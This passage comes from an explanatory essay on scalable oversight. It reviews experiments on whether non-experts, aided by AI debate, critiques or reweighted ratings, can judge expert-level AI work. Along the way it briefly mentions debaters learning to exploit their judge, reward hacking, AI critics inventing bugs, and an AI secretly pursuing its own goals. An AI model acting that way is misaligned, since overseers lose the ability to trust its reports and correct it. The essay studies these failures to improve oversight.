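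The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher had a clear preference, defined as a difference of at least two points and "strong" confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with 60% of them, narrowly better than chance. The other models scored no higher than chance could explain, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a score can easily be off by ten percentage points, so differences between models mean little.

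The models failed partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it responded to, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Like the researchers, they had been instructed not to focus on this. When both proposals responded to the same question, the question seemed to drive 42% of the models' justifications, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 percentage points.

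Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall 60%, it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs. A judge that is wrong this consistently has detected something relevant but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, like the overseer who reads race conditions backwards.

Misweighting may be only part of the problem. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when only the order of the two proposals changed. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, the models often learned shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. TASTE compares verdicts without recording what the models noticed, so it can't show whether they also overlooked features.

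TASTE is a reason not to let an AI assistant choose between proposals for a non-expert overseer. A verdict that is right 60% of the time should get about a fifth of the weight of a reliable one, by the same calculation as for unreliable reports of race conditions. But an assistant that judges proposals poorly could still help the overseer by pointing out that somebody has already run the proposed experiment.

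AI models do much better on some other tasks that call for expert perception. The automatic systems tested in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* marked between 33% and 44% of the professionals' translation errors, fewer than other human annotators but more than WMT's assessors. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes a newer AI evaluator that detects errors as well as experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost. Such an evaluator could show a non-expert where the errors are instead of only scoring the translation.

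Models can also do well at research when they get to see results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight AI research problems while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same result as the best human expert on each problem with less than half the compute. A model that sees results can correct a bad guess after the next experiment, whereas a judge of proposals has to predict how the experiments will turn out. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models Baig and colleagues tested, so the two studies don't show that any single model is much better at designing experiments than at judging proposals.

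### When experts disagree

The 77% agreement in TASTE comes from pairs chosen because one researcher had a clear and confident preference. Across all same-question pairs on which the researchers had a preference, they agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, which is close to chance. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement with researchers outside the discussion, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only for judgments made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%.

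Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used AI models to sort the causes of disagreement.

| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| The researchers expected different results, for example from a technique or a future AI system | 23% |
| They valued importance, feasibility and novelty differently, or combined them differently | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
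| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Experts therefore differ from each other in some of the same ways that non-experts differ from experts. A researcher who doesn't know the earlier work can't see that a proposal lacks novelty. Unfamiliarity with earlier work, misreading and confusing text together account for 32% of the disagreements, compared with 21% for differences in how researchers weight features. The largest group of disagreements doesn't fit either category well. If one researcher expects a technique to work on future systems and another doesn't, they give the same feature different values, but nobody can yet tell which of them has misread it.

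Some of the misreading may come from haste. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. More time would probably reduce misreading, but it wouldn't make people value novelty equally.

Professional translators agree more than this, but still imperfectly. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of professionals who mark errors of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, where 1 would be perfect. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, one professional gave nearly twice as many penalty points for accuracy errors in German as another (1.55 compared with 0.82 per passage). The more lenient of the two recorded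 more errors as awkward style, so they may have noticed some of the same phrases but classified them differently. The six professionals also worked on partly different documents, which explains some of the gap.

Showing one expert another's marks could help to establish whether the first overlooked an error or disagrees that it is one. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), professional translators revised error marks made by themselves, a colleague or an automatic system. A translator who left a phrase unmarked the first time but keeps a colleague's mark on it probably overlooked the error, while one who deletes the mark has seen the phrase and disagrees. The test is imperfect because people may defer to an existing mark, as medical students did to a suggested diagnosis.

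Disagreement among experts also affects how non-experts' scores should be interpreted. An overseer who judged exactly like a typical researcher would score about 77% on TASTE, so one who scored 70% would be 7 points below expert performance, although 30 points below a perfect score. The same overseer might score even lower if the researchers had kept the pairs on which experts were unsure. Studies that collect several independent expert judgments of each item avoid treating a perfect score as expert performance. For example, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) uses translations that professionals had annotated two or three times, so researchers can compare how much a model differs from an expert with how much two experts differ from each other. If Baig and colleagues had treated one researcher's first scores as the truth, the other researchers would have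 appeared to lack expertise.

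## What sandwiching experiments have measured

The judges in most of those studies worked without help. Sandwiching experiments give non-experts help from an AI system and test whether it brings their judgments closer to those of experts. They could show whether help makes people notice features they had overlooked, but only if overlooking those features was what held them back. Non-experts in these experiments may lack any of four things.

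- *Access to a text.* The judge answers questions about a story that only the AI system can read.
- *A fact.* The judge doesn't know, for example, which drug interacts with which.
- *Time.* The judge has five minutes for a story that takes half an hour to read.
- *A feature.* The judge has the whole output, enough time and the relevant facts, but doesn't register something that an expert's verdict depends on.

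People who are given a missing text, a missing fact or more time can usually recognize what matters. Someone who hasn't read a detective story still knows what an alibi is, so a single quoted sentence can change their mind. All three views of expertise predict this, so it doesn't count for or against any of them. The non-programmer with the balance patch, by contrast, already has every line of code and could spend all afternoon reading it. Only experiments on people in that position can test whether non-experts fail to encode features and whether help changes that. The line between facts and features is blurry, though, because learning that a server runs many copies of a program at once may be the first step toward seeing the collision.

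### Exam questions and a timed story

The first sandwiching experiment used people who lacked facts or time. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot much weaker than current ones. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, many of which require specialized facts. Others came from QuALITY, a set of questions on stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to answer. The results cover four people per task, who answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then 100 without it.

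| Correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the chatbot did better than people alone or the chatbot alone. But the experts on QuALITY were people who had read the story without a time limit, so the gap between them and the participants came mostly from reading time. Participants narrowed the gap by asking the chatbot for quotations and finding them in the text.

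Bowman and colleagues relaxed the sandwiching design. They used answer keys instead of experts and showed participants the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. They also excluded the best participant on each task, who had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help, because these two people already had what the chatbot could provide. Even so, participants sometimes accepted confident false claims that they couldn't check. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the group's combined answer reached the highest possible confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct.

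*Confirmation bias* reanalyzed the data and suggested that much of the improvement on MMLU came from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest. People who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly, both in the original data and in a replication. We would expect the opposite if cross-examining the chatbot had caused the improvement, although harder questions probably also led to longer conversations.

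A rough calculation shows how well people could score with this strategy. With four options per question, a person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%. If they instead use the answers of a chatbot that gets 57% right for the questions they don't know, they will score 43% plus 57% of the remaining 57%, or about 76%, which is almost exactly what people scored with the chatbot. The calculation assumes that people can tell what they know and that the chatbot does equally well on the questions they don't know. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, a little below the actual 77%, and *Confirmation bias* accepts that deferring to the chatbot doesn't explain the QuALITY result.

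Someone can follow this strategy without being able to judge the chatbot's answers at all. The strategy's benefit also shrinks as models improve, because people can add at most five points to the score of a model that already gets 95%.

### Law, medicine and an invented language

*Confirmation bias* also reports two experiments in which participants could rarely rely on what they already knew. The questions were about contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI system's own answer was correct 75% of the time.

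In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. These people were right more often than the others when the model was wrong, but were not significantly more accurate overall.

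In 72 cases, people answered correctly although the model had originally been wrong. In 20 of these, the model simply argued for the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people got it to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or did both. Anyone can notice a contradiction, and in a weak model it is a useful proxy for an error that only an expert would recognize. But this proxy fails when a model is consistently wrong, because its answers don't contradict each other.

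The second experiment gave people more time and access to the internet. In it, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer written by GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, and then did about 20 minutes of research. Half of them also got a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Those with the list averaged 73% correct, and those without it averaged 74%. Ten other people who used only the internet also averaged 73%, and the best two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

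The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, possibly because they counted each true statement they confirmed as support for the conclusion. Subject experts judged only about 40% of the suggested research questions likely to help. But whenever GPT-4 was wrong, the experts thought at least one of its suggestions could lead a non-expert toward the correct answer. People who already believed GPT-4's answer didn't benefit from that suggestion.

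These tasks still don't separate failing to notice a feature from lacking a fact. One Lojban question depended on whether a word meant "cry" or "scream", which a dictionary can settle. Deciding whether an exception in evidence law covers a particular statement may require noticing a detail that a layperson would miss. The published version of *Confirmation bias* cautions that null results for these simple methods reveal little about scalable oversight in general.

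### Debates about a hidden story

In a *debate*, two debaters, usually AI models, argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for a single answer and the judge may be able to ask it questions. They typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

Some of the best results for debate come from experiments in which the judge can't read the text. Michael and colleagues (2023) let debaters read a QuALITY story but hid it from the human judges, who were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in consultancy occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) also found that debate helped judges who could not see the story. Making the debaters more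 persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. More capable consultants reduced accuracy, because judges agreed with them more often even when they were arguing for the wrong answer.

When debaters disagree about a story the judge cannot read, a quotation can settle the dispute. Suppose one debater argues that the butler had left the house by nine, and the other quotes a sentence in which he serves coffee at ten. The judge will see the contradiction because they already knew how to interpret such a sentence and only needed to be shown it.

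Quoting the balance patch to a non-programmer adds nothing, because they have already read the conflicting lines. The debater has to explain how the lines interact, but the opponent can argue just as fluently that they can't, and the non-programmer can't tell who is right by rereading the code. Debate's success when stories are hidden from the judge therefore shows that it can find relevant evidence and get it to a judge, but not that it can help a judge recognize a feature in text they could already see.

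Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate has a smaller advantage when judges can read the passage, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from finding evidence. They also note that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not choose makes consultancy an artificially weak comparison. In *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it prefers. According to *Confirmation bias*, no published experiment known as of 2025 had shown an oversight method beating open consultancy with human judges and a then-leading model.

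### Judges who can see everything

Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models to judge stronger ones on tasks including mathematics, coding and logic. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy there than in the hidden-story experiments. However, judges were more accurate with debate when the model they were overseeing had chosen a wrong answer.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who has the whole task and the proposed answer. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its answer. A second model, the critic, could agree or disagree with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The visual puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2 and require working out a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid.

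Debate beat open consultancy in three of the five model combinations tested, raising judges' scores by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers. Judges there approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and seldom rejected more of the right ones. A single objection from the critic produced almost all of the benefit, and letting the two sides reply to each other added little.

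In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when a critic was present. One judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With only five combinations, and both conditions failing in the same two, it is hard to tell how much each condition matters.

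This is closer to a test of unseen features, because a critic can make a hard-to-find flaw easy to check. For example, the critic might supply an input for which a program gives the wrong result, and the judge can work through that input without having found the flaw. On the puzzles, one judge could solve only 12.5% alone but could still use a critic's objection that the proposed rule didn't fit a grid.

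But these judges were not laypeople. The three that judged code could solve between 52% and 65% of the problems themselves, so they had most of the concepts they needed and had just missed a particular error. A non-programmer may not be able to work through the input at all. The judges in the successful combinations also became about as accurate as the critic, so the method probably can't catch many errors that the critic misses.

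Carro and colleagues tested debate with human judges, without hiding a passage from them. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that used consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

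The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but participants had started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that merely made everyone unsure would also have raised accuracy to about 50%. The percentages imply that this condition had about 92 participants, too few to rule out chance as the explanation for the final score of 57.6%. Participants also mainly lacked facts. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never flew needs to learn about Concorde, not to notice something new in the question.

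In another condition of this experiment, which is more relevant to features, participants read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. If the debate had taught them something general, they should have done better than chance. They got 58.4% right, with a margin of error from 49% to 67%. This was not significantly better than guessing, so the experiment doesn't establish whether anything carried over. Carro and colleagues describe the result as evidence that the benefit does carry over, because it was close to that of the people who answered the original question.

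### Evidence, critiques and verdicts

Fact-checkers can also see the whole output and still lack what they need to judge it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people rated whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers calls this a kind of sandwich because the raters are worse at fact-checking than the assistant, which is worse than experts.

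The assistant was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for an average human rater, but it did worse than people on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Jain and colleagues tested different forms of help on those 280 sentences. Overall accuracy improved significantly only when raters saw the search results and quotations alone. When the assistant's verdict was right, this evidence raised the raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, the raters scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

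Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy to about 86% when the assistant was right, but made them significantly less accurate than they would have been alone when it was wrong. Similarly, the medical students saw real signs when someone suggested the right diagnosis and imaginary ones when the suggestion was wrong. Showing raters two opposing arguments, as in a short debate, neither helped nor harmed them much.

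A quotation from a website works here much as a quotation from a hidden story does. The rater knows how to compare it with the sentence, so the assistant only has to find it. In a later round, when raters from the same pool had more experience, the evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and unaided raters averaged 82.7% on the full set. They had probably learned to find the evidence themselves, although some of the improvement may come from weaker raters dropping out. Showing experienced raters the assistant's full output, with verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate.

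Jain and colleagues got their best overall result, 91.3%, by accepting the assistant's confident verdicts and giving the remaining sentences to people who could see its evidence. People can therefore improve a system that is more accurate than they are. On this task, they did so by checking sources, which they already knew how to do.

An AI critique gives a reviewer more information than a quotation because it names the problem. Elasky and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in code written by AI, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Jain and colleagues add that CriticGPT, the code critic in one of these studies, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A reviewer who confirms a bug after reading a critique may have understood the bug or may have trusted the critic.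 Counting confirmed bugs doesn't distinguish these possibilities, but testing whether the reviewer rejects critiques that describe made-up bugs would.

### Asking users about small decisions

Another way to help non-experts is to split the decision into smaller ones before the AI system does the work. In Zhou and colleagues' method, an AI agent divides a plan for a website into a tree of small topics, such as how the pages should look or who may log in. It asks the user to choose or rank options for each topic, adjusts its later questions based on the answers, and then writes a detailed description of the website.

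Zhou and colleagues scored each description by the share of required properties it contained. They compared their method with an ordinary conversation in which the AI model asked the user what they wanted.

| Model that wrote the description | Ordinary conversation | Tree of small questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.9% | 55.4% |

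Zhou and colleagues report a "54% improvement", which is Gemini's relative gain, from 35.9% to 55.4%. In this comparison, another AI model played the non-expert user. In a small test with a real non-expert, who worked on ten websites, the descriptions also improved as the person answered more questions.

These results are about finding out what users want. The researchers gave the simulated user descriptions of real websites, and it answered questions based on them. The real participant also worked from requirements that the researchers supplied. Both had a list of desired properties, so they could recognize one when the agent asked about it.

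A real customer who orders banking software has no such list. They can say they want the balance to be right, but they may have no opinion on which kind of lock to use. Asking smaller questions makes it easier for people to express preferences they already have. It can also raise a topic they hadn't thought of, but they then need to understand why it matters, and this experiment didn't test whether they would.

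### Whether someone else can isolate the flaw

Supporters of scalable oversight can reply that non-experts only need to recognize a flaw once someone isolates it, which is usually easier than finding it themselves. A review posted below *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* makes this argument against the post's claim that the overseer's ignorance is the main bottleneck. The reviewer points out that people can understand many ideas they could never have invented. If checking weren't generally easier than inventing, someone who solved a hard problem would be no better at convincing others than someone with a wrong solution.

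The critics in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues support this reply when their objections lead to something checkable. The one-minute instructions for sexing chicks also support it, because they let people use a difference they had never found themselves. A non-programmer might follow a diagram of the collision in the balance patch. If AI systems could turn most hidden flaws into demonstrations like this, non-experts could judge much more than they can now.

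But people don't always know when they have failed to understand an explanation. The post argues that trial and error won't help either, because a client who can't tell that anything has gone wrong has no reason to correct it. An incorrect demonstration could also convince someone who can't check its assumptions. In the diagram, the non-programmer has to accept that both copies of the program can read the balance before either saves it, but a lock elsewhere in the program may already prevent this.

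Irving (2025), in *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight*, proposes a way to work around mistakes that people keep making. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. The debate sometimes depends on a person's answer to a smaller question. Irving assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of these questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose a rule that selects up to that fraction of the questions, and replace the answer with any he likes whenever the debate uses one of them.

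If both debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win exactly when there is an argument for her claim that would survive errors on any set of questions of that size. Suppose ε is 1%, fewer than 1% of questions are about simultaneous access, and Alice is defending the balance patch. If her argument depends on the non-programmer's answer that two lines can't run at the same time, Bob can overrule that answer. Alice then needs other evidence that the non-programmer can read, such as the final balances from thousands of test runs. The non-programmer doesn't have to see the race condition, because the debate doesn't rely on their judgment about it.

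This could prevent many bad approvals, but the 1% is hard to measure. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters might learn to ask mostly questions from that 1%. Researchers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they still have to find out how often people answer them wrongly. When a reader asked how anyone could measure this without knowing the right answers, one suggestion was to have larger teams with more expertise spend longer on the questions, which would mean relying on experts again.

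The protocol can also reject good work. Suppose the test runs aren't available and Alice is defending a patch that has no race condition. Bob can overrule every answer about simultaneous access, so Alice loses, just as she would with the faulty patch. The protocol therefore rejects both patches, which the non-programmer had given the same high score. This is safer, but it still doesn't distinguish the good patch from the faulty one. That requires evidence that a person or a test can evaluate correctly.

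Debate may have other benefits when developers use it to train models. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues as the first evidence that training with debate reduces *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. The study compared debate training with ordinary training on feedback from AI models. In another recent study, debate training made models better at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

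### Subtasks that still need an expert

When an oversight method breaks a hard judgment into smaller questions, some of these will still need judgment that people may not have, as Bowkis and colleagues argue. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. One smaller question might be how much the developer can learn about the new system from an experiment on a different model that was deliberately trained to misbehave. A person can understand that question and still have little idea how to answer it.

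Most existing methods assume that one person can answer each smaller question clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree on some of them, as the AI safety researchers did when they scored the same proposals. Breaking up the work still helps if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original, but nobody knows how often they are in AI safety research.

Some features also appear only when the parts are considered together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that an AI system is safe. An overseer who checks them one by one might find each paper sound and conclude that the evidence is very strong. But if all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption about how AI systems behave, they could all be wrong. Nobody who sees only one of the papers, expert or not, can notice that they share the assumption. Someone has to compare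 the papers and recognize which similarities matter.

The argument that a non-expert only needs to recognize an isolated flaw works if the objection comes down to something the overseer can already judge, such as a wrong balance or a contradiction. If it comes down to a question such as how relevant an experiment is, the overseer may still fail to perceive the same feature as before, even though the problem is smaller.

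### An experiment that could separate the views

Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing oversight methods on tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard. Such tasks could also test the three views of expertise if researchers recorded what people noticed before they received help, and then tested them without it.

Researchers could prepare many patches like the balance patch, each in two versions that differ only in one flaw, such as a race condition or an error message that shows a customer someone else's balance. They would confirm each flaw by running the program. Each participant would see only one version of each patch, because seeing both would reveal the difference.

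The experiment would have four stages.

1. Experts and non-experts read a set of patches. For each patch, they list everything they noticed that affects its quality, and then they rate it.
2. All the non-experts receive the same list of feature names, including "race condition". Otherwise, any help that mentioned a race condition would also act as a hint to look for one.
3. The non-experts rate a second set of patches in one of four groups. The *control* group gets no further help. The *weights* group learns how much each feature counts in the experts' ratings. The *labels* group sees marks on the lines that contain each feature, with a short explanation. The *misleading-labels* group sees similar marks and explanations on harmless lines.
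4. Everyone rates new patches without help. Some resemble the earlier ones, and others have the same flaws in a different kind of program, such as one that sells theater tickets.

If non-experts give the faulty and sound versions the same average rating in the first stage, their lists can help show whether they missed the flaw or didn't care about it. A small difference in average ratings is also ambiguous. If experts take off six points for a race condition and non-experts take off an average of two, every non-expert may have noticed it and underrated its severity, or a third of them may have noticed it and taken off the full six points. The individual ratings and lists would distinguish these cases.

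The three views predict different results in the later stages.

| | Experts encode different features | Both groups share features but weigh them differently | Non-experts can learn the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists before any help | Non-experts leave out important features | The lists mostly agree | Non-experts leave out important features |
| Correct weights | Little improvement | Most of the gap closes, including on new patches | Little improvement |
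| Correct labels | Improvement that mostly disappears on new patches | Little improvement over the control group | Improvement that lasts on new patches |
| Misleading labels | People accept them but don't apply them to new patches | People reject most of them | People accept many of them and look for the wrong thing in new patches |

The misleading labels are important because correct labels can improve ratings even if people simply follow them. Someone who can see a race condition once it is labeled should also recognize when a harmless line is labeled wrongly. The medical students' mistakes suggest that this prediction may be too strong, since a wrong suggestion can also make people misread a feature they know. Giving experts misleading labels would show how often they make this mistake too.

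The experiment would need a fair number of participants. Suppose each group has 50 people who each accept or reject 20 new patches, half of them faulty. Even if non-experts couldn't tell faulty patches from sound ones, their acceptance rates for the two could differ by about six percentage points by chance. Researchers would also need enough patches with each flaw to analyze it separately, since non-experts might only need to be told how much weight to give a missing test but need a long course to recognize a race condition.

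The lists have a weakness because people can't always name what they perceive. Professional chick sexers sorted chicks almost perfectly but would have written very little. A feature missing from someone's list should therefore count as unseen only if it doesn't affect their ratings either. If people in the labels group do well on new banking programs but not on the program that sells tickets, they have probably learned to recognize race conditions only in banking code.

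## What reweighting non-expert judgments can recover

Debate and similar methods try to elicit better judgments from people. Reweighting uses judgments people have already made, which takes much less work because nobody has to look at the outputs again. It can't distinguish patch A from patch B if every overseer notices only readability and tests. But real groups of overseers are seldom that uniform. One person in ten may notice race conditions, or everyone may notice them occasionally. Some methods can use these partial observations, while others discard them.

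### Pooling many raters

AISI's research agenda suggests pooling the judgments of several raters. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but keeps the errors that people share. Suppose each of *n* raters makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ. The sum of their errors then has a variance of *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ², because it contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

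variance of the mean = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*

If σ² is 1 and ρ is 0.4, the variance falls from 1 with one rater to 0.46 with ten and 0.406 with a hundred. It never falls below 0.4, which is about the variance that two or three raters with independent errors would give.

If no overseer encodes race conditions, they all overrate patch B by the same 6 points, so their average is also 6 points too high. Pooling corrects misreadings when people misread different patches, and it corrects weights when some people care too much about readability and others too little. It doesn't help when everyone misreads the same confusing line or everyone cares too much about readability.

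Suppose one overseer in ten notices race conditions and takes off the full 6 points. The average then drops by 0.6 points for each race condition. That penalty is much too small, but a developer with enough ratings could detect it and, with some expert scores for comparison, scale it up. A majority vote would erase it, because the other nine overseers would always outvote the one who noticed.

Pooling works well in some tests. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (2020), Rinner, Kittler and colleagues had 1,245 people sort magnified images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, with at most 25 seconds per image. The researchers then simulated groups by drawing several people's answers at random and taking the most common one. They treated an answer as confident if the person gave it at least as quickly as usual.

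| Accuracy | All answers | Confident answers only | Unconfident answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One non-expert | 58.6% | 61.4% | 51.9% |
| Four non-experts | 64.9% | 65.9% | 56.0% |
| Eight non-experts | 68.5% | 68.4% | 59.3% |
| One expert | 68.4% | 74.1% | 55.6% |

Eight non-experts together did as well as one expert. This counts against the idea that less experienced people can't see the relevant features at all, since combining votes can't produce a reliable diagnosis if everyone is guessing. But "non-expert" here meant anyone who didn't report more than ten years of experience with this kind of image. Of everyone who registered, 44% were qualified dermatologists and another 26% were training to be dermatologists, so most of the non-experts probably knew the relevant concepts. Eight pooled experts might also have done better than one, but too few experts rated each image for the researchers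 to test this.

If eight raters were each right 58.6% of the time, with independent errors spread evenly over the other six diagnoses, their vote would be right about 94% of the time. The actual figure was 68.5%, so many raters must have made the same mistakes on the same images.

*Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (Kentley, Weber and colleagues, 2023) tested the perception of features more directly. Users of a phone app looked at 248 images of skin lesions and said whether each showed a particular feature, such as dots, lines or blood vessels. Few were dermatologists, and the largest identifiable group was medical students. The researchers measured agreement with κ, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Across the six features, the typical user's agreement with the majority of a dermatologist panel ranged from 0.71 to 0.84.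 Agreement between pairs of dermatologists ranged from 0.44 to 0.79, but this comparison favors the users because a panel's majority is steadier than any one dermatologist.

The app's users could clearly see the features, but the app had given them a tutorial and practice images, and the researchers excluded anyone who got less than 83% of the screening items right. The researchers also dropped three features on which the experts themselves agreed very poorly. The result fits the view that non-experts can learn features once somebody names them, but it doesn't show whether the users would have thought to look for dots when deciding if a lesion was dangerous.

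### Weighting by confidence

AISI suggests that a developer could give less weight to choices a rater was unsure about, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In the skin-lesion study, keeping only confident answers raised a single non-expert's accuracy by nearly three points but did not improve the accuracy of groups of eight. Perhaps unsure people scatter their votes over several diagnoses, so most of their errors cancel out in a large group anyway.

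Confidence is useful for misread features if people can tell when they are unsure of what they saw. It is much less useful for unseen features, because someone who doesn't know about a flaw has no reason to doubt their judgment. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who handed over code with a silent defect were usually confident in it.

Weighting by confidence can even reduce the influence of the one overseer who noticed a problem. Suppose nine overseers miss the race condition and rate their confidence at 5 out of 5. The tenth suspects a collision and takes off 6 points, but is unsure and rates their confidence at 2. The patch loses 0.6 points in a plain average, but only 6 × 2/47, or about 0.26, when the scores are weighted by confidence.

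Measuring which raters are well calibrated would avoid some of this, but the developer would need questions with known answers. If those questions don't include race conditions, a non-programmer may be very well calibrated on them and still be confidently wrong about patch B.

### Estimating who is reliable

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how reliable raters are without knowing any correct answers. It requires several raters to label the same items, and it alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating each rater's reliability.

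1. Take the raters' votes as a first guess at the true label of each item.
2. Estimate how often each rater makes each kind of error, treating those guesses as correct.
3. Guess the labels again, now giving more weight to the raters who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guesses stop changing.

For a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally common, a rater who is right with probability *p* gets a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The weight is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so the first rater counts as much as about five of the second. Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 10% of the time gets −2.2, so the method can reverse an inverted reading by itself, provided that most of the other raters are right. According to *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026),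 later versions also estimate how hard each item is.

Whether reweighting helps with a feature that most raters don't see depends on the question the developer asks. Suppose three of ten overseers are programmers, and all ten answer the question "Does this patch have a race condition?" The seven non-programmers always say no, so their answers carry no information about which patches have the flaw. The three programmers say yes to the same patches. From this agreement, the method can infer that there are two kinds of patches and that the programmers can tell them apart, so their three answers can outweigh the other seven.

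But suppose the developer asks only "Is this a good patch?" The seven non-programmers approve the readable patches and reject the ugly ones, agreeing with each other almost perfectly. The method assumes that raters make independent errors, so it can't distinguish a shared error from a correct answer. It will probably treat the non-programmers' shared taste as correct and rate the programmers as unreliable. If so, the reweighted result is worse than a plain average.

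*Finding the Signal in the Spam* estimates the quality of items and the competence of raters together. It attributes unreliable ratings to raters who know little about the subject and to raters who click through tasks for money. Such a method can detect people who click at random because their errors are independent, but it should have more trouble with people who share a gap in their knowledge, since they tend to make the same errors.

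Developers who train language models usually collect comparisons rather than labels. The standard model of comparisons, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each output a score *s* and assumes that people usually prefer the output with the higher score. One common extension adds a reliability α for each rater:

probability of preferring *i* to *j* = 1/(1 + e^(−α(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*)))

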